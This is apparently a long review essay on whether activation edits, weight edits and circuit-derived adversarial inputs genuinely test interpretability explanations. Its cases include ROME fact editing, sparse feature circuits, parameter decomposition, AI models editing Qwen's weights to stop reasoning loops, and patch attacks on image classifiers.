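In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied a much shorter plan in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", the correct article depends on a noun it has not yet written. A program selected features that were active at the word "is" and either promoted the planned noun or responded to texts containing it. If the models use these features to choose the article, switching the features off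 should make correct answers less likely, and multiplying their activations by five should help where the model had failed.

Both predictions held when the right article was "an", but the edits had little effect when it was "a", the more common article. The researchers suggest that a model needs the plan mainly when it has to depart from its usual choice. Multiplying random features did not help.

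They also tested the rival explanation that the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly, without an intermediate step that works out the article. They boosted the planning features while freezing all the others, which left only the direct effect. The boost then did harm as often as it helped, so most of the benefit must pass through other features. In rhyming couplets, the same models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom wrote the line to lead up to it, which is consistent with Jacopin's results.

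*What's the plan?* (2026) proposes testing the words leading up to a rhyme separately from the rhyme itself, by deleting the last word of a line the model wrote under an edit and having the model supply it again. If the model was writing towards the new rhyme, the rest of the line should make that rhyme more likely than it would be after a line steered towards a different one.

### Removing features that people judged irrelevant

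In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used an explanation to change how a classifier treats a whole set of new examples, whereas the predictions about poems and capitals each concern one prompt.

Researchers built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find a circuit of 67 features that accounted for the classifier's answers. They read texts that activated each feature, looked at the words it affected, and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. Many of these promoted language associated with women. The researchers then switched off all 55.

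They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, the gender column gives the percentage of answers that match the person's gender. The ideal is about 50, which would mean gender doesn't affect the answer. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
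| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The retraining used the original biographies, in which gender still predicted profession perfectly. The concept bottleneck, a rival method, classifies a text using only how closely it matches each concept on a list. Two of the comparison methods had an advantage over the human judges, because the researchers used labels from the balanced data to find the 55 neurons or features that contributed most to detecting gender.

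The judges made their choices without those labels, so they could not have adjusted the selection to fit the result. They predicted the direction of the effects but not their size. They expected the classifier to rely less on gender and still recognise the profession, and it did both. If the features had accompanied gendered language without influencing the classifier, removing them would not have reduced its reliance on gender.

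The judges did as well as the selection based on labels, and better for the worst group. One possible reason is that some features help detect both gender and profession. A selection based only on gender would remove these features, while a person might keep them.

The comparisons don't include removing a random 55 of the 67 features. On average, that would keep only about two of the 12 features that the judges kept, so it should damage the recognition of professions if the judges were right. Removing neurons is a weaker control, because it changes both the kind of part removed and the way of choosing it. Marks and colleagues couldn't repeat the human judgement with neurons, because they found almost no neurons interpretable.

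### From a sparse model to an ordinary one

In all of these language-model studies, researchers found the features with a second network trained to imitate the activations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, which left so few connections that the researchers could trace some circuits completely.

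One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary transformer, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two, to find out whether the ordinary model uses the same information.

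The researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark's type from "double" to "single". When they translated this change into the ordinary model, its probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. In another test, they used the sparse model to make a line beginning with "return" look like one beginning with "while", which should end in a colon. The ordinary model became more likely to write a colon, though the effect was smaller.

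The researchers knew from the circuit which symbol should become more likely, but they had chosen the parts to edit partly by ablating them on the same task. The translated edits should have failed if the sparse model had solved the task in a way unrelated to the ordinary model's. But training had rewarded the two models for working correctly when they exchanged activations partway through a calculation, which built in some correspondence between them. The edits therefore don't show that an independently trained sparse model would reveal the same mechanism.

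### Editing the weights

An edit to activations lasts for one run, whereas an edit to weights affects every later input. Parameter decomposition tries to make weight edits predictable by splitting a table of weights $W$ into simple components. For an input $x$,

$$Wx \approx \sum_c u_c\,(v_c\cdot x)$$

Each component measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is present in the input and adds that amount of the direction $u_c$ to the output. We can think of $v_c$ as what the component reads and $u_c$ as what it writes.

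Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method looks for components where only a few matter for any given input and removing any combination of the others has little effect. They then tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They couldn't simply link "o" to the colon, because colons are usually ordinary punctuation.

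In one layer, they found six components that were active on the first character of an emoticon and had little or no activity elsewhere, even on the same characters in other contexts. They chose one and replaced its output vector with $-\alpha\hat{o}$, where $\hat{o}$ is the direction that makes "o" more likely and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. The component adds this vector multiplied by $v_c\cdot x$, which is negative at emoticons, so the minus sign is needed to make "o" more likely there. For example, if $\alpha = 3$ and $v_c\cdot x = -2$, the component adds $6\hat{o}$. Where $v_c\cdot x$ is zero, the edit has no effect.

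The edit raised the probability of "o" as intended. Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on text across the whole dataset where the component doesn't matter. For comparison, they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a standard technique, to train small additions to the same table of weights. With 947 training examples, LoRA balanced the intended effect against both kinds of side effect better than the edit did. With ten examples, it did better than the edit near emoticons but worse on the rest of the text.

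The prediction was precise, and the explanation determined which weights to change. The edit mainly tests which inputs the component responds to, since a component that responded to every colon would have put "o" after ordinary punctuation too. It reveals almost nothing about the component's original output, because the researchers overwrote it. They also say that they cherry-picked the task after noticing that the model seemed to have a few components devoted to emoticons. LoRA's better results don't count against the explanation, since training can find a good edit without one. In this case, the training also relied partly on the explanation, because the researchers had used the component to select the training examples.

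Another of their experiments shows the difference between predicting an effect and interpreting one afterwards. After "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two components lowered this to 0.046 and made other closing symbols more likely. The researchers inferred that the components help single out the angle bracket. They may be right, but they drew this conclusion from the edit itself, so they would need another edit to test it.

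The decomposition also doesn't reliably predict which components can be removed without changing the output. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations among the components that supposedly didn't matter for a given input. Removing the worst combination found after 20 steps of search changed the model's predictions by a divergence of 0.83, and after 320 steps the divergence was 40.2. Removing supposedly irrelevant components would usually be safe, but could occasionally change the output drastically.

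In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) measured how precisely such edits work in larger models. They used their own decomposition, which links each component to a feature in the model's activations. For each target feature, they estimated which components affected it most and removed them from the weights. They divided the change in the target by the change in all other features, then took the ratio of this result to the result of removing an equal number of randomly chosen components. A ratio of 1 means the edit was no more precise than a random one.

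| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 0.9 |

They measured the changes with a separate sparse autoencoder, so their method gained no advantage from being judged by its own features. Still, a ratio of 6.7 doesn't mean that the edit affected only its target. In Qwen-3-8B, the change in the target was about a twentieth of the change in the other features. The older method's poor results suggest that the emoticon edit, which used a hand-picked component in a much smaller model, was not typical of what that method would achieve elsewhere, but they don't contradict the emoticon result.

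These ratios test whether the components have separate effects, not whether anyone understands what they do. To test understanding, Cao and colleagues used a circuit in GPT-2 small that other researchers had described in 2022. In a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", one attention head attends to the repeated name, Tom, and helps later heads avoid it. Cao and colleagues identified two components that seemed to produce this attention. When they removed both from the weights, the head's attention to the repeated name fell substantially.

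The 2022 study had already established what the head does, so the decomposition only had to identify the weights responsible. The result supports the decomposition's choice of components, but it concerns an intermediate step in the circuit. If the account of the whole circuit is right, removing the components should also make the model more likely to answer "Tom", unless other heads compensate.

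## Edits that worked without a correct explanation

Cao and colleagues could check their edit of GPT-2 small against a circuit that other researchers had already described. Without such a description, an edit's success is not enough to confirm the explanation that suggested it. The edit can work as intended even if the explanation is wrong, or if the explanation is right but the edit does not rely on the mechanism it describes.

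### Locating a fact and rewriting it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent the words "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore the activations at one token and one layer to their values from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carry information that the answer depends on.

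Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered the most at layer 15, where it recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring only the neurons' output across ten consecutive layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's output recovered 1.6. They concluded that neurons in the middle layers look up facts when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

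Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the output weights $W$ of one such layer as a memory. The activations of the layer's neurons at the end of the name are the key $k$, and the layer's output $Wk$ is the stored value. To store a new value $v^*$, ROME changes the weights to

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{(C^{-1}k)^T k}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps to protect them from the change. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$.

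To see what happens to other facts, suppose $C$ is the identity matrix and the key for the Eiffel Tower is $(1, 1)$. The layer's output for this key is $(3, 0)$, which stands for Paris, and we want $(0, 3)$, which stands for Rome. A landmark with the key $(1, -1)$ has no overlap with $(1, 1)$, so its output stays the same. A landmark with the key $(1, 0)$ overlaps by half, so its output shifts by $(-1.5, 1.5)$, which is half the change from Paris to Rome.

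Meng and colleagues tested ROME by using it to insert false statements into GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in virtually every case, and in 96.4 per cent of paraphrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, the correct answer remained more probable than the false one 75.4 per cent of the time. Edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, and the researchers took this as confirmation of the tracing results.

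However, the explanation determined only which layer and token to edit. ROME uses gradient descent to find $v^*$, an output for that layer that makes the model give the new answer. This search can succeed even in a layer that doesn't store the fact, if later layers respond to that layer's output.

### The best layer to edit

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing a layer should work best for the facts with the strongest tracing effects there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, mainly on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, and found almost no relationship between tracing effects and editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

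They also tried other editing methods and goals. Tracing helped somewhat when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which is close to what tracing measures. Even then, it explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

This is consistent with the averages that Meng and colleagues reported. Middle layers can be good places to edit in general, even if differences in tracing results between facts don't help predict where to edit each one. But a claim about where the model stores a particular fact should help us edit that fact.

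One reply is that tracing and editing test different things. Later layers receive whatever an earlier layer adds, so an edit can insert a new answer at a layer that normally contributes little. Hase and colleagues conclude that knowing where a model carries information may not show how best to change its behaviour, though they don't argue that tracing is useless for studying how the model works.

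The weak relationship between tracing and editing may also reflect a tracing method that locates facts poorly. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that adding noise can point to different parts of a model than replacing the subject with another name. Restoring several layers at once also exaggerated the peaks in the tracing results.

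*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), by Guo and colleagues, gives some support to this more hopeful reading. They compared edits to components chosen for their effect on the output with edits to components that earlier work had identified as looking up facts about a subject. The edits to the lookup components held up better when the researchers rephrased the question or tried to retrain the model on the old fact. This suggests that locating a component can guide editing when researchers also have an account of what it does.

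### A pathway the model leaves idle

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how an intervention can change a model's output through a route the model doesn't normally use. The paper studies subspace patching, a form of interchange intervention that copies only the part of the activations lying along a chosen direction. Researchers often use gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output as desired.

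A network with three hidden neurons is enough to show the problem. For an input $x$, the neurons and the output are

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals $x$ and comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron also holds $x$, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second has a large output weight, but it contributes nothing because its activation is always zero.

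Now a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in activations from a run on 5:

| What the researcher copies | Hidden neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| First neuron | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Second neuron | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third neuron | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Direction $(1, 1, 0)$ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The position along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ depends on the sum of the first two neurons, which is 1 in one run and 5 in the other. To raise the sum to 5 while moving only along that direction, the researcher must add 2 to each neuron. This gives the second neuron an activation of 2, which no input produces, and its output weight turns this into the missing 4. Judged by its output, this edit is as good as copying the third neuron. But it uses information from the first neuron to change the output through the second, and the network never connects those two neurons.

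Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2 small, on the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. When they removed the part of a direction that later layers can't read, most of its effect disappeared, as it would in the toy network. They also found such directions in factual recall, and showed that a rank-one weight edit can have the same effect as patching along one of them. That would explain how ROME can rewrite a fact in a layer that plays little part in recalling it.

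In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed that explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable can also meet the definition of an illusion. A test based on that definition can therefore reject good explanations. They also argued that the illusions in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

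The rebuttal weakens the claim that one can recognise an illusion just by splitting a direction into the part that later layers read and the part they don't, because a trained network may well spread a variable over both. The toy example still holds, though. Patching $(1, 1, 0)$ controls the output perfectly, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network uses its second neuron. Makelov and colleagues didn't reject subspace patching. In the same task, they found a direction that behaved as it should, in a location suggested by earlier circuit analysis.

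### Stopping Qwen's loops

An experiment from November 2026 shows that a language model can be controlled without being understood. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without using gradients. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small open model that several groups have since edited in different ways. It has a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it often repeats the same lines until it runs out of space. In this mode, 93 per cent of its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, and it scored 7.9 per cent.

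Besides the raw numbers, Astra had a Python session and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems, as Honnibal (2026) pointed out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*. The prompt also mentioned looping as a possible problem, according to *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). Astra confirmed that the model looped, wrote pairs of short texts with and without repetition, and used the differences in activations to construct a direction $d$ associated with repetition.

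It then subtracted multiples of $d$ from the output weights of 64 neurons in layer 15 and another 64 in layer 19. Each neuron has 1,024 output weights, so the edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model. If $a$ is the list of neuron activations and $s$ contains the multiples, with zeros for all the other neurons, then in each layer

$$W' = W - d\,s^T, \qquad W'a = Wa - (s\cdot a)\,d$$

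This is a rank-one change, as in ROME. It pushes the model away from $d$ by an amount that depends on how active the chosen neurons are. Wang and colleagues therefore describe it as a special case of activation steering, an established technique that adds a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs.

The MATH-500 score rose to 48.1 per cent, and the share of answers that reached the token limit fell to 33.1 per cent. The score on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, rose from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent. These figures come from one run. Separate runs with 10 and 25 batches of practice problems scored only 12.3 and 14.1 per cent on MATH-500.

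Astra's explanation was that looping held the model back and that the neurons of layers 15 and 19 write a direction that produces the loops. The results support the first part well but are weaker evidence for the second, because Astra pushed the model away from the direction instead of only removing what the neurons wrote. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes the edited layers as adding the opposite of what they added before.

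The edit also doesn't show that the 64 neurons in each layer belong to a looping mechanism. Astra spent about eight hours and 28 batches choosing which weights to change and by how much. Barry treated the choice as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve exactly. Each solution took about a minute, and the method achieved the same result while changing an eighth as many weights. Wang and colleagues kept Astra's direction but used training to decide how strongly to push at each moment, which improved the edit further.

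Wang and colleagues also found that the direction worked substantially better when it came from Astra's short invented texts than from Qwen's own answers. The invented pairs may isolate repetition better, since Qwen's looping answers also differ from its other answers in difficulty and subject. But the result is also consistent with the direction steering the model well without being the cause of its loops.

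### The same improvement from the output end

Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same model, benchmarks and sampling settings. The prompt did not mention looping, but Claude received summaries of the model's activations, which Astra may not have had. Claude raised the MATH-500 score from 6.7 per cent to 51.4 per cent with 10 batches of practice problems, 55.2 per cent with 25 and 58.1 per cent with 50.

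All three edits scaled down the final normalisation, which rescales the activations just before the model turns them into a score for each token. In the longer runs, Claude also lowered the score for "Wait", which the looping answers kept repeating, and raised the score for the marker that ends the thinking. None of the edits removed an internal looping direction. The 50-batch edit changed only 6,144 weights. A software fault kept Claude from saving that kind of change in the shortest run, so it adjusted the last four layers to similar effect.

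Scaling every token's score by the same number $s$ is equivalent to changing the temperature $T$, the setting that determines how random the model's choices are:

$$P(i) \propto e^{s z_i/T}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. With $T = 0.6$ and $s = 0.6$, the model behaves as if the temperature were 1.0. Suppose that at each step of a loop the token that continues the loop scores 2 points more than a single alternative. At a temperature of 0.6, the model picks the alternative 3.4 per cent of the time and repeats a 20-token phrase exactly about half the time. At 1.0, it picks the alternative 11.9 per cent of the time and repeats the phrase exactly only 8 per cent of the time. (The real settings also include a penalty for tokens the model has already used, and the scaling strengthens that too.)

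Kundu found that the scaling alone raised the MATH-500 score to 22.1 per cent with $s = 0.6$ and to 20.9 per cent with $s = 0.68$, the value Claude chose in the longest run. That is about a third of the full gain. On IFEval, the scaling accounted for nearly all of the gain, and the other changes added nothing measurable.

Kundu also counted loops directly instead of relying on the token limit. In the unedited model, 89.7 per cent of answers ended in a loop. Scaling of 0.6 alone cut this to 27.7 per cent, but 76.9 per cent of answers still ran out of tokens because the model rambled without repeating itself. Measuring loops by the token limit would therefore have shown little change from the scaling, even though most of the loops had gone. The full edits reduced looping to between 1.4 and 7.1 per cent, although 29 to 39 per cent of answers still reached the limit.

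In the 25-batch run, Claude considered removing the average difference between the activations of looping and finished answers. It decided against this because the difference also reflected ordinary reasoning and problem difficulty. Kundu found that the difference was nearly at right angles to the output directions that Claude changed. Claude's edits therefore stopped the loops without acting on the internal state that distinguished looping answers from finished ones.

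Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, edited the model in a third way, by selecting the weights with the largest gradients and training only those on the model's own correct answers to practice problems. In each of the first three layers, the selection favoured the channel whose activation is closest to constant. Changing the weights that multiply a constant activation adds a constant vector to the layer's output. Syed confirmed this by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model, which worked as well as an edit confined to those channels.

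When answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, training between 140 and 139,750 weights raised accuracy from 15.4 per cent to between 39.0 and 45.5 per cent. Training 1,398 weights at random positions gave 16.3 per cent, so the choice of weights mattered. In Syed's tests, Astra's edit scored 6.7 per cent at that limit but did better than the trained edit at the full token limit.

Astra and Claude both failed to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops. Astra moved its MATH-500 score from 6.8 per cent to at most 7.7, and Claude's edit took it from 9.2 to 8.3, which could be chance. This is good evidence that the edits to Qwen removed an obstacle rather than adding mathematical ability. It doesn't favour Astra's explanation of the loops over any other, because no method of stopping loops should help a model that rarely has them.

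### How much depends on the sampling settings

Astra's sixfold gain also depends on the settings used to run the unedited model. Kundu first tested it at a temperature of 1.0, which Qwen's developers recommend for general text in thinking mode, and it scored 19.6 per cent. At 0.6, the setting Takehi and colleagues had used, it scored 7.8 per cent. Turning off thinking mode, which is off by default, made a much larger difference. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent rerun in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52 per cent with thinking off and the same token limit.

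| Change to Qwen3.5-0.8B | Where it acts | MATH-500 score, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None, thinking on | | 6.7 to 7.9 |
| Astra's edit | Layers 15 and 19 | 48.1 (52.1 in Syed's rerun) |
| Claude's 50-batch edit | Output scores | 58.1 |
| Scaling of the final normalisation alone | Output scores | 20.9 to 22.1 |
| Syed's trained edits at full strength | Mainly the first three layers | 45.6 to 45.7 |
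| No edit, thinking off | | 44 to 52 |

All of these runs had a limit of 32,768 tokens. Goworek and colleagues likewise conclude that the gain comes from stopping the loops, and they cite an analysis in which the gain shrank sharply under other sampling settings. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, objects that the original post didn't compare the edit with ways of stopping loops that take fewer resources.

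This is largely right as a criticism of the claim that Astra made Qwen better at mathematics, and Takehi and colleagues say that their edit removed an obstacle. In Kundu's baseline, every MATH-500 answer that the unedited model finished was correct, so its score depended entirely on how often it finished. The settings do not show that Astra was wrong about the direction. But if a change of temperature and a switch in the prompt's format also reduce the loops, we can't tell from a higher score which internal cause Astra found.

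### Repaired controllers

The same experiments included networks that steer vehicles, where it is easier to see what an edit did. One of Kundu's networks drives an underpowered car that has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. The network had learned to push right on every step, and it failed in all 1,024 test episodes. Another controls a spacecraft and had learned to hover without landing. Claude received each network's weights, the simulator's code and a recording of one failure. It had to reply with a diagnosis and a set of edits, without testing the edits first.

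All five edits to the car network succeeded in at least 99.9 per cent of episodes. With the best edit to its network, the spacecraft landed between the flags in 85.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 80.3 per cent for a hand-coded rule that comes with the simulator.

Claude's diagnoses were also correct, though incomplete. It noticed that the car network's output layer always favoured pushing right, and that the engine is too weak to climb the hill directly. It also noticed that the other network held the spacecraft's vertical speed at zero and hardly responded to its height. Kundu checked this on the recorded flight, where the network's preference for firing the main engine changed by 27.7 for each unit of vertical speed and by only 2.0 for each unit of height.

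But in all ten edits, Claude put in the same textbook controllers it had used when writing networks for these two tasks from scratch, rather than repairing what the networks had learned. Nine of the edits switched off the trained neurons, and the tenth outweighed them by a wide margin. The diagnosis explained why the old controller failed, but the new one would have worked even if the diagnosis had been wrong.

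Astra's repair of a different network relied more on what that network had learned. The network drove a car that had to reverse before it could jump over a ramp, and it never did. Astra changed 3.5 per cent of the network's 171,664 weights in one reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. The edit added a separate path through a few neurons in each layer. According to Kundu, this path switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, and the trained network then drives the rest of the way.

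### Controls that separate use from bypass

If an edit works through a trained mechanism, it should fail when that mechanism is missing. A researcher could test this by applying the same edit to a network of the same design with random weights. The nine edits that switched off the trained neurons should work just as well in the random network. Astra's ramp edit should still get the car over the ramp, but the random network couldn't drive it after that.

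Randomising everything in a language model would destroy the behaviour along with the proposed mechanism, so the researcher has to disable only the mechanism. If ROME changes the stored fact that a model retrieves, blocking the path from the edited layer to the later components that normally retrieve the answer should restore the old answer or prevent any answer. If the model still gives the new answer, the edit works through another path.

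Recording the unedited model's activations can reveal a pathway the model doesn't use. In the toy network, the second neuron is zero for every input, so an edit that sets it to 2 creates a state the network never reaches by itself. For Qwen, someone could measure how far the activations lie along Astra's direction in looping and in finished answers, then move the looping ones only as far as the typical value for finished ones. If that stops the loops, the direction probably carries something the model uses. If it takes a push well beyond that value, the direction may just be a way to change the output that the model doesn't normally use.

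The explanation also predicts that adding Astra's direction to answers that would otherwise finish would make the model repeat itself. Most ways of disrupting the model wouldn't have this effect, and neither would raising its temperature. The comparison would be a random direction of the same length, added to the same neurons.

Researchers can test a rewritten fact by its side effects in the same way. If an edit has changed where the model places the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, the model should also give Italian as the language spoken around the tower. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) found that editing methods often fail to produce such consistent changes. A failure doesn't prove that the edit was superficial, since the model may store the related fact separately. But consistent changes would be hard to explain if the edit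 had only made the model output "Rome" for one kind of prompt.

Combining two edits can show whether they remove the same cause of failure. Syed added a half-strength version of the trained edit to Astra's and reached 62.2 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 52.1 per cent for Astra's edit alone and 46.7 per cent for the half-strength edit alone. If each edit had fully removed the same cause of the loops, combining them would have added nothing. Either the edits act on different causes or each leaves part of the same cause in place. Measuring the activations along Astra's direction after Syed's edit would help distinguish these possibilities, because they should already be weaker if the cause is shared.

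## Adversarial inputs designed from knowledge of a circuit

Some edits succeed by replacing a trained mechanism, so they reveal little about how that mechanism worked. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the input instead of the network. If their explanation is that a network recognises sharks partly by their teeth, they should be able to predict what else it will misclassify as a shark.

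### Fooling a network without understanding it

Most adversarial examples come from a search that doesn't require understanding how the network works. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and use the gradient calculation from training to find how each pixel affects the error.

Suppose a classifier chooses between "cat" and "dog" by a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, where each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01 raises the sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. This can change the label even though nobody would notice the change in any pixel. The attacker needs to know the sign of each weight, but not what any weight is for.

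In a network with many layers, a program calculates the gradient and adjusts the input as many times as necessary. *A Minimalist PyTorch Physical Adversarial Patch Attack*, by balisujohn, uses this method to train a patch that fools the image classifier VGG-16, whose weights stay frozen. A successful patch shows that the classifier has a weakness but doesn't explain the cause.

An adversarial input derived from a circuit has to meet a stricter condition, because its designer must name the network's wrong answer before running any search. For example, the two accounts of the exclusive-or network were enough to work out that they imply different outputs for the input (0.5, 0.5). Naming the answer matters because many strange inputs cause some kind of mistake.

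Even when the network makes the predicted mistake, the support for the explanation depends on what a rival account would have predicted:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{mistake} \mid \text{explanation})}{P(\text{mistake} \mid \text{rival})}$$

If the predicted mistake has a probability of 80 per cent under the explanation of the circuit and 1 per cent under a rival explanation, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the first explanation by 80. If its probability under the rival is 70 per cent, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.14. The rival is often a simple correlation in the training data, which someone could guess without looking inside the network.

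### Baseballs and sharks

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, designed some of the first inputs of this kind. They collected about a million activations from InceptionV1 and arranged them on a map with similar ones close together. They then averaged the activations in each cell of the map and made a feature visualisation of each average. To compare two labels, they kept the cells that contributed to either and sorted them by which label they contributed to more.

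When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they found a cell on the shark side whose picture resembled both a baseball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. In the network's last layer, this cell most strongly supported the label "baseball", so they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The network classified the photograph as "great white shark" when the baseball was small and as "baseball" when it was larger.

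Another cell, which contributed more to "scuba diver" than to "snorkel", showed something round, shiny and metallic and also contributed strongly to "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. A third comparison suggested that adding noodles to an image of a frying pan would make the network classify it as a wok.

Carter and colleagues tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 images from the training set. The patches changed the answer to the intended label in about two in five images, and in about half when the researchers chose the best corner of each image and the most effective patch size. That choice is itself a small search, so the lower rate better measures the prediction. They also compared each patch with random noise, to check whether the pasted objects worked merely by covering part of the whale.

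The baseball is better evidence than the noodles. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans, and anyone who had looked through those photographs could have designed the same attack. Sharks and baseballs don't appear together, so few people would have thought of the baseball without seeing the atlas. Its success supports the claim that the network uses one detector for stitching and teeth. A plain white ball would be a useful comparison, because it should work less well if the attack depends on the stitching.

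The atlas shows which detectors favour a label, which was enough to predict which way the answer would change. Because it doesn't show how earlier layers compute those detectors, it gave no warning that the attack would fail on three images out of five.

### Formulas for neurons

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used a program to describe what each neuron detects. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that classifies photographs of places. For each neuron, the program searched for a combination of labelled concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that covered the same parts of the images as the neuron's strongest activations. It scored each formula by

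$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both the formula and the activation}}{\text{pixels in either}}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels and "water" covers 300, with 80 pixels in both. The IoU is 80/320, or 0.25. If "water and not blue" covers only 120 pixels and shares 75 with the neuron, its IoU is 75/145, or 0.52, so it describes the neuron better.

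Mu and Andreas then looked at the weights from these neurons to the network's labels and picked connections that seemed odd. One neuron that responds to ice and igloos also contributes to the label "clean room". When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". This worked reliably across positions and sizes, unless the igloo was very small. Pasting a cradle into a street could produce "fire escape", but less reliably.

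Another neuron responds to water that isn't blue and makes the network more likely to answer "swimming hole". Turning the water blue changed the network's answer from "swimming hole" to "grotto". Unlike the igloo example, this change also fooled several networks with other designs trained on the same photographs. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the networks learned the same bias from their training data.

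The blue water is therefore a more general weakness, but it is weaker evidence about this neuron. Someone could predict that weakness from the colour of the water in the training photographs. The igloo attack is harder to explain that way, because the other networks learned from the same photographs and gave a different answer. But the igloo changes the activations of many neurons. A researcher could test whether the ice neuron is responsible by pasting in the igloo while holding that neuron at the value it had before. If it is responsible, the network should answer "corridor" again.

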